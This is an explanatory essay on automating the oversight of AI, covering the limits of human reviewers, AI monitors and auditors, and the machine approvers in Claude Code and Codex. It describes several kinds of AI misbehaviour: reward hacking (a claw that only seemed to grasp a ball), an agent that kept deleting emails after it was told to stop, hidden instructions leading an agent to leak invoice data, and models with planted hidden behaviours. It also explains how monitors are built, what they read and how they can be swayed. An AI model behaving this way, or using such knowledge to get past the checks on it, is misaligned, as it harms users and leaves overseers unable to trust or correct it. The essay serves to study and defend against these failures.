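# The automation of oversight: machines that supervise machines and advise societies

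## What oversight is and the three stages of automating it

Oversight of a machine means checking what it does against a standard, with the power to correct it. A radiologist oversees software when rereading scans it has marked, and a bank employee oversees a fraud filter when reviewing card payments it has blocked. The supervisor is whoever does the checking. The principal is the person or organization that both the machine and the supervisor act for, which in these examples is the hospital or the bank.

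Supervisors used to be people almost by definition, and much law still assumes that they are. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. But the companies building the most advanced AI increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The statement adds that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight. Other AI systems now advise governments and the public on what the rules should be.

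### The four tasks of oversight

Take an invented case. A city office pays housing benefit and receives about 2,000 claims a month. Software reads each claim, works out the entitlement from the city's rules and prepares the payment. A clerk oversees the software, and the clerk's work has four parts:

- **Observing.** The clerk opens the claim, the supporting documents and the amount that the software produced.
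- **Judging against a standard.** The clerk compares that amount with the city's rules, such as the income ceiling.
- **Intervening.** The clerk corrects the amount, holds the payment or tells the supplier to repair the software.
- **Answering for the result.** The clerk, or the office, has to explain and make good when a claimant appeals, or when the city's accountants ask why the same error went out for six months.

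The first three correspond closely to the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then check the effect. Answering is not part of that loop, but it belongs on the list because people often receive this task without the means to do the other three. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to prevent it, so that blame for a failure moves from the designers to an individual overseer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, describes something similar in consumer products. It observes that OpenAI acknowledged "new risks" when it announced software that acts on a user's behalf, and then cast the user as the responsible party.

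An organisation can automate each task separately. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made this point about any system that people and machines run together. They separated acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and argued that a designer can set each of these anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In the clerk's job, a program could automate observing by collecting the claim, the documents and the payment on one screen and leaving everything else to the clerk. It could automate much of the judging by comparing every amount with the rules and marking the mismatches. It could also automate an intervention, with hardly any judgement, by holding all payments above a certain sum until the clerk releases them.

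Answering for decisions is hard to automate. A machine can keep the log, draft the letter that explains a decision and even issue a refund, but a person still has to answer for the decision if someone appeals. Saying that an office "has automated its oversight" therefore means little without specifying which tasks machines have taken over. Automation also alters the tasks left to people. As Parasuraman and colleagues put it, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A clerk who used to read claims and now reads alerts has to learn what the alerting program tends to miss.

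### Oversight and control

Writers on AI policy often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them by time and level. Control happens before or during operation and uses operational measures, such as a technical limit, a shutdown procedure or a person who must approve each action. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of management and policy. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly detects them, repairs the damage or gives someone a reason to do better next time. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for both.

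In the benefits office, a cap on automatic payments is control, and a monthly review of past decisions is oversight. Testing the software before the city buys it also counts as oversight under their definition, because the test informs a management decision but does not itself limit what the software can do. This explains their claim that all preventive oversight depends on control. If testers find that the software misreads self-employed people's income, those people are not protected until someone changes the program or blocks it from handling their claims.

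The distinction is useful because timing matters: a review in March can't prevent a family from losing its flat in January. But the distinction depends partly on what counts as one system, as Manheim and Homewood show with a factory. Quality inspection at the end of an automated production line looks like oversight if the line and the inspectors are two systems, and like control if they are one. Machine supervisors blur the distinction further, since an operator can often switch the same program from reporting a suspicious action to blocking it. From here on, therefore, "oversight" has the broad sense and covers both.

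### Tools, delegates and autonomous agents

Tallinn and Ngo (2022) argued for handing supervision to machines before most of the systems that now do it were built. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, their chapter in a handbook on responsible AI, begins with three ways people might relate to an advanced AI system.

In what Tallinn and Ngo call the tool paradigm, a system performs specific tasks through an interface that someone designed in advance, as a search engine does. Full autonomy is the other extreme. The system acquires goals during training and pursues them for as long as it runs, and people may not have control or a veto. A delegate falls between the two. It accepts a task in ordinary language, infers what its principal wants and makes its own decisions along the way, but has no lasting goals outside the tasks it receives.

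Tallinn and Ngo expect general-purpose systems to move beyond the tool paradigm, because no fixed menu can cover everything such a system could do, and nobody can specify in advance every decision involved in, say, running a company. They regard full autonomy as avoidable. Competition is the main pressure towards it, because a system that never waits for a human decision is faster than one that does, as high-frequency trading already shows on a small scale. If automation stops at delegation, a system that keeps to its brief will pass up useful actions outside it and will not actively prevent its user from making a series of bad choices. Tallinn and Ngo accept these limitations because they mark a boundary short of full autonomy.

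Delegates need watching because training may not give them the goals their developers intended. Developers may reward the wrong thing by mistake, and even when the reward is correct, a system may learn a stand-in for the intended goal. Tallinn and Ngo imagine training a system to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps that would disable it. The system learns to avoid the traps, but the trainers cannot tell from its score whether it does so to finish its tasks or because it has come to value survival for its own sake. They could try to separate the two goals by sometimes ordering it into a trap and rewarding it for going. Outside a toy world, though, there are too many such correlations to foresee, so Tallinn and Ngo propose that ordinary users keep evaluating AI systems after release, with their evaluations used in further training.

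They then argue that even this will fall short in the long run. One reason is that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to tell whether it is behaving as intended. Experts in chess and Go already have trouble telling a machine's blunders from its brilliant moves. A system may also act faster and generate more data than people can follow.

The reason that worries them most is that training on human approval rewards whatever wins approval. In an experiment they cite, a person rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. It need not have intended to deceive anyone, since this was an easier way to earn the reward. Supervisors can penalise such tricks when they spot them, but training still rewards the ones they cannot spot.

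Tallinn and Ngo suggest using AI to supervise AI, and they divide the options into supervision tools and recursive supervision. Supervision tools help people to supervise. They include reward models, which learn to imitate human ratings of behaviour, and interpretability tools, which are meant to explain how a network arrives at its actions. In recursive supervision, another AI delegate does the supervising, and a further delegate might supervise it in turn. Their main example is debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

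The division is not sharp. A reward model may score billions of training steps that no person ever sees, which is a lot of independence for a tool, but it still counts as one because it has a single narrow job and does not choose what to investigate. The argument also has a gap, because the fact that people can be manipulated does not show that machines are harder to manipulate. Tallinn and Ngo report evidence that machines can be manipulated too. In one set of experiments, when people stopped supplying fresh ratings, the systems in training found undesirable behaviour that the reward models still scored highly. Their case therefore supports adding machines to human evaluation, but not dropping human evaluation.

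### Agents, monitors and auditors

The delegates of 2022 were hypothetical. The closest systems today are AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools and making their own choices along the way. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a transition from models that produce text and images to agents that plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Bengio and colleagues say agents differ from earlier generative AI because they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. An agent working for a member of the public might browse websites and, with permission, log in to that person's accounts. Data & Society has observed researchers using coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, where the agents can connect to databases and other computers.

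Kolt analyses AI agents with the economic theory of principals and agents, which deals with the much older problem of getting good work out of someone who acts for you, knows things you do not and may have other interests. An employer can ask for records, and the user of an AI agent can ask for the transcript, which contains the agent's actions, messages and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

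Two kinds of machine supervisor use such material. A monitor checks an agent's activity as it happens or soon after, and flags or blocks whatever looks wrong. An auditor, which may be a person or a machine, examines a model or a set of records to answer a defined question, such as whether a model flatters its users. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a test bed for machine auditors. It consists of 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation, that the models do not confess to when asked. The researchers also built an agent that investigates the models with a set of tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it uses auditing agents because potential behaviours are too numerous and complex for its researchers to test by hand.

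An agent that audits another model is already a simple form of recursive supervision. Tallinn and Ngo described recursive supervision as speculative, which now better fits the more elaborate schemes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using "scalable oversight" protocols in production. These protocols, such as debate, are methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. So far, companies have mostly adopted the simpler arrangement in which one model examines another's behaviour.

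### The three stages

Oversight can now be automated in three stages. In the first, people supervise machines. In the second, machines supervise other machines, and in the third, machines advise societies. The stages follow a logical order, but all three exist side by side. A city council could take a machine's advice on its benefit rules while a clerk still checks payments by hand.

The clerk's job described above belongs to the first stage. Suppose the clerk has time to read 100 of the month's 2,000 claims, which may be enough while the software only calculates. Then the city replaces the software with an agent that writes to employers, requests missing documents and settles discrepancies itself. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), based on a literature review and interviews with civil servants, found that public bodies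 traditionally rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, whereas agents need continuous supervision. An approval given when the city buys the agent covers very little of what the agent will later do.

At the second stage, the city installs another system to monitor the payment agent. The monitor reads the transcript of every claim, compares the outcome with the rules and holds the payments that look wrong. The clerk now sees only those payments. The monitor does almost all of the observing and a large part of the judging and intervening, but the office still answers for errors. Someone also has to check for errors that the monitor misses. The clerk could sample the payments it passed, or the city could give that job to a third system, which would make the supervision recursive in Tallinn and Ngo's sense. The council still sets the income ceiling, however many systems are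 added.

In the third stage, AI advises on the rules themselves, including that ceiling. The council asks an AI system to study five years of claims, appeals and letters from residents, and to recommend what the benefit rules should be, including whether the ceiling should rise and whether savings should count against a claimant. The councillors keep the formal decision.

Until now each machine, whether at work or supervising, has applied a standard that people gave it. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) describes regulation as a combination of setting standards, gathering information and intervening to bring behaviour into line. The payment monitor gathers information and intervenes, while the adviser helps set standards. In practice this division is not quite exact, because a monitor that must apply a vague rule, such as one requiring "reasonable efforts" to find cheaper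 housing, partly sets the standard as it applies it.

Still, the change affects what it would mean for the machine to be wrong. A claimant who receives too little can show the error by comparing the payment with the rule, but there is no such rule for checking a recommended income ceiling. People can check the adviser's arithmetic, or whether it summarised the letters fairly, but residents who agree on every figure may still disagree about who deserves help, and any method of combining their views into one recommendation involves further choices. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, a study that draws on the law governing expert government agencies, identifies two dangers in a related setting, using AI to govern AI. The first is that the people in charge may be unable to understand a system's decisions or tell whether they serve the user's interests. The second is that delegation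 may undermine the legitimacy of governance even where the decisions are good.

A mistake in the standard also affects everything that applies it. If the council follows the system's advice and adopts a badly chosen ceiling, the agent will apply it when paying benefits, and the monitor will not flag the payments.

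## Why people struggle to supervise fast and capable machines

A clerk can sit in front of a payment system all day without preventing a single wrong payment. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the reduction of risk as the main purpose of human oversight and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

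- **Causal power.** The supervisor can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** The supervisor knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor wants to do the job properly.

On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. An effective supervisor is therefore a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and a job can fall short on any of them.

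A broken stop button gives its user no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A working button is hardly better if the user has only a fraction of a second to press it. Lack of power may also change how people see their own part in events. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

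A supervisor can see the whole of a request and still lack the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request can refuse it but has no reason to.

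Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. They count this wandering as a lack of self-control, even though the job is at fault. Someone who slams a stop button by reflex does have self-control in their sense.

Even a conscientious supervisor's intentions can go wrong. A personnel manager may have to keep hiring software fair while inviting only the strongest candidates, and these duties can conflict. Accountability usually makes supervisors more careful, but one who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand.

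### Bainbridge's ironies

These problems are older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described them in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

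Operators usually have to take over from a machine when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a process may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

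Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can pay effective attention for only about half an hour when very little happens on a display. The designer therefore adds an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

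Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the company had found not good enough for making the decisions.

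Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. Where a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wanted the computer to use methods and a pace that the person could follow, even if that made it less efficient. The most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get the least practice.

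### Volume and speed

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or refuse 1,000 agent actions a day and spends 30 seconds on each. That takes 8.3 hours without a break. With 10,000 actions it takes 83 hours a day, more than ten people can manage in eight-hour shifts. To finish in 8.3 hours, a lone reviewer could spend three seconds on each action or check only one in ten. A random one-in-ten check will, on average, miss at least nine-tenths of isolated bad actions.

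Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review requests, with 20 using each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions. The last column below shows the median decision time multiplied by 1,000, as a rough guide to a day's work.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Time for 1,000 requests |
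|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 4.5 hours |
| The action with its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 6.5 hours |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 10.7 hours |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 9.2 hours |

Giving reviewers more information cut unsafe approvals by almost half but more than doubled review time. Whether rearranging the facts helped is less certain. After adjustment, the redesigned screen's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point advantage to a 3.8-point disadvantage. When a violation depended on how several steps were connected, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The study probably overstates how well reviewers perform in practice, because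 half of its requests were unsafe, and someone who sees one bad request a week has much less reason to stay alert.

In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

Speed is a separate difficulty because adding reviewers does not slow a machine down. Bainbridge saw no role for a human response to failures that develop within seconds. The system had to respond automatically, and if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process. AI agents can create similar situations. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but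 it started deleting real emails and continued after the researcher told it to stop. An approval step enforced by the software would have made the agent wait, but every such step gives reviewers more to check.

### Attention, automation bias and approval fatigue

Even a reviewer with enough time may not look closely. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

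The bias is partly a sensible response to a reliable machine. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is usually right, it is rational to attend to other work. Data & Society therefore warns that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

It is less clear how strongly the bias affects experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts working on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. But experts can also be affected. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the information needed to catch the error was available.

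In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python skills on familiar work. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. Two tasks had correct code, two had an error that made automatic checks fail, and two had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

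Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether someone had checked properly, and time spent was a better one. The tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so 39% is not a general rate for programmers.

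Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A visible failure may therefore keep people alert for about one task, but the groups were small, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure.

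Over months, scrutiny seems to decline as well. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code became 22% less frequent. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

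Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as requests for permission pile up. Some users respond by switching the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

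Yan's results suggest that cutting the number of prompts may not improve supervision. Yan had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and took 142 seconds for all 18, about eight seconds per action. Another 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach.

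Participants in the rules group explicitly approved most of the overreach that got through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Yan added some participants to the rules group alone late in recruitment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Sessions lasted only a few minutes, so neither group had much time to grow tired. People also approve requests because each one looks helpful on its own.

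### Lost skill and work beyond the supervisor

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have. The World Economic Forum article raises the same concern about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to sense that a clause is missing.

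There is little direct evidence yet on how fast people who supervise agents lose skill in the work they delegate, but a study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that the loss would matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People seem to catch errors through skill in the underlying work, which delegation leaves unused. However, the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

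Even a skilled supervisor may face work that is too hard to evaluate. People can often check an answer they could not have produced, just as anyone can test whether a key opens a door, so Bainbridge's "impossible task" is too strong as a general rule. Checking becomes difficult when no such test exists or when the test is incomplete, like the automatic checks in the programming study.

According to the World Economic Forum article, human experts answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, and the leading AI model about 94%. If their mistakes were independent, the model would be the correct one in about nine out of ten cases where only one of them was right. An expert who always deferred to the model would get more answers right than one who never did, but would catch none of its errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of ways to help human judges, describes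 this as the challenge of assisting people who know that an AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

### Whether better design can help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way agents are now designed makes these weaknesses worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has a job to finish and must also grant permissions, judge each step and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces plans and written reasoning faster than the user can review them. Developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and completed tasks, and treat oversight as a separate matter.

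Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not measure it. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training on these approvals then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim, which give the next user less to question. Human approval failed in the same way with Tallinn and Ngo's robotic claw, which only seemed to grasp the ball.

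The proposed remedies are for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Some slow users down at important moments, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption their approval rests on. Others save users' attention by defining what an agent may do without permission, grouping related actions into one review, and having a program do the checks that need no judgement.

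Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They should not give oversight to someone who benefits from approval, or reward reviewers for the volume of output. They can also look for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data. Bainbridge worried that if designers artificially raised a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, a similar idea, the operators would stop trusting it.

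Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The programming study gives them some support, since regular users of agents were no better at finding defects. It also suggests that training may help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of that gain.

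A more serious objection is that no redesign will let people keep up with the volume. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agent-written code "does not scale" and in practice becomes a rubber stamp. It recommends having an independent agent review the code and involving people only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. Its claim that human review provides no genuine assurance goes too far. The reviewers with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped three-quarters of the unsafe requests, and the programmers found more than a third of the silent defects.

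The arithmetic behind the objection is correct, however. Someone who reviews for six hours a day at 33 seconds per decision, the median with that screen, can handle about 650 actions. If agents take 10,000, more than 93% of them have to be decided some other way. Breaks and moments of reflection improve each decision but reduce the number a person can make. Of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, only those that keep actions from reaching the reviewer, or bundle them together, reduce the volume.

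Both positions reserve human attention for selected cases, so they are closer than they look. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly recommends that the depth of review depend on the risk of each change. The disagreement is about who or what selects those cases. Users could select them in advance by writing rules, but most of Yan's participants declined to commit to rules and asked the agent to check with them each time.

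## Replacing the human approver with a machine

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given that selection to a model. Their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and both used to ask the programmer before taking riskier steps. In 2026 each company introduced a mode, called auto mode at Anthropic and Auto-review at OpenAI, in which a second model answers most of these requests. Few handovers from the first stage to the second are this direct, because the model makes the same decision about the same action, at the same moment, as a person used to.

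### How the two reviewers work

In Claude Code, many actions need no approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists reading and searching files, and editing files in the project folder, where the programmer can undo changes. Most other actions, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, a language model that answers "allow" or "block".

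The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is "block", the same model reasons through the case at length before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions from the work of Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process stopped 0.4%.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and whatever its tools return. An agent about to delete something might write that the user had implicitly agreed, which could sway a classifier that read it. Tool output is risky because outsiders can hide instructions in a file or web page. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, then without tool output the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic left everything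 in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Auto-review depends on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files Codex can change and cuts off the network by default. Codex works freely inside the sandbox, and the reviewer steps in only when Codex asks to act outside it. The reviewer is also a Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it reads a compact transcript that includes tool output and the working agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier but is also more exposed to persuasion and planted instructions.

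| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Removed | Included if the user can see them |
| Tool output | Removed | Included |
| When the agent has to stop | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |

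Both reviewers aim to block many of the same actions, such as sending secrets to untrusted places, hunting for passwords and irreversibly destroying data. They also consider what the user asked for. Auto mode treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not allow the agent to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies. Users can add limits such as "don't push", which forbids the agent to upload code. However, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that such an instruction can be lost when Claude Code compresses a long conversation, because the classifier re-reads it from the transcript each time.

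A blocked agent usually looks for a safer route, and the user hears about it only if that fails. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have gone to the user.

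In an unattended run, nobody is available to approve a blocked action. In March, Claude Code ended such a run after repeated blocks. By September, it skipped the blocked action and continued. A machine reviewer can also overrule a person who is present. A Codex user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

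### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Anthropic had announced a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update of 22 October extended the default to most other Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week.

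According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its authors checked against the software on 12 November, confirms this and lists exceptions. Unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit and the configuration for US health data still start in manual mode.

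OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a guide from May, notes that requests still went to the user by default. Trębacz and colleagues report that by the end of April the mode accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August.

### Testing people against the classifier

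Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default is a controlled coding study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

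The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Each session had only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Those with long sessions may also have differed in other ways, such as a habit of clicking quickly, though the pattern fits earlier findings on approval fatigue.

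Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both the tester and the classifier allow it, together they stop 943 commands (89.6%). The classifier alone stops 937 (89.0%). Stopping the other six requires 1,053 people to answer every request in their sessions.

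The gain is small mainly because the testers caught so few commands overall. They also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, refusing only six of 116 (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's verdicts, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and joint detection would have reached 90.5%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. Six cases are few, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if the cases were independent.

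So a person who reads the same request as the machine, as carefully as these testers did, is a poor backup. To add much, the person would have to read far more carefully or check something the classifier does not read, such as the contents of the script a command will run.

### The argument for the handover

The case for making a machine the default approver rests on four premises:

- People miss too many dangerous actions.
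- The machine misses fewer.
- The machine's errors are no worse than the ones people make.
- People keep authority over the decisions that matter.

The study supports the claim that people miss too much, but its testers had little at stake because they could not lose their own work or damage their employer's systems. People did much better in the approval experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, where the best group stopped 76% of unsafe requests. However, unsafe requests were unusually common in both.

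The result depends heavily on how attentive people are. If people caught 76% of the classifier's 116 misses, joint detection would rise to about 97%. The study therefore compares the classifier with inattentive people and leaves open how it compares with careful ones. Anthropic's engineering post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most requests are harmless. The settings people choose are better evidence of how closely they supervise it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. As of June, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have much the same effect. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it runs,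 so it adds a check for those users where there was hardly any. I think this supports the new default better than the 13.6% figure does.

#### How well the machine does outside the study

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. It also wrote the classifier's rules and ran a test with "clearly dangerous" commands, which may be the kind such rules cover best. Outside tests therefore deserve more weight, although Anthropic commissioned some of them.

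Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across all the synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

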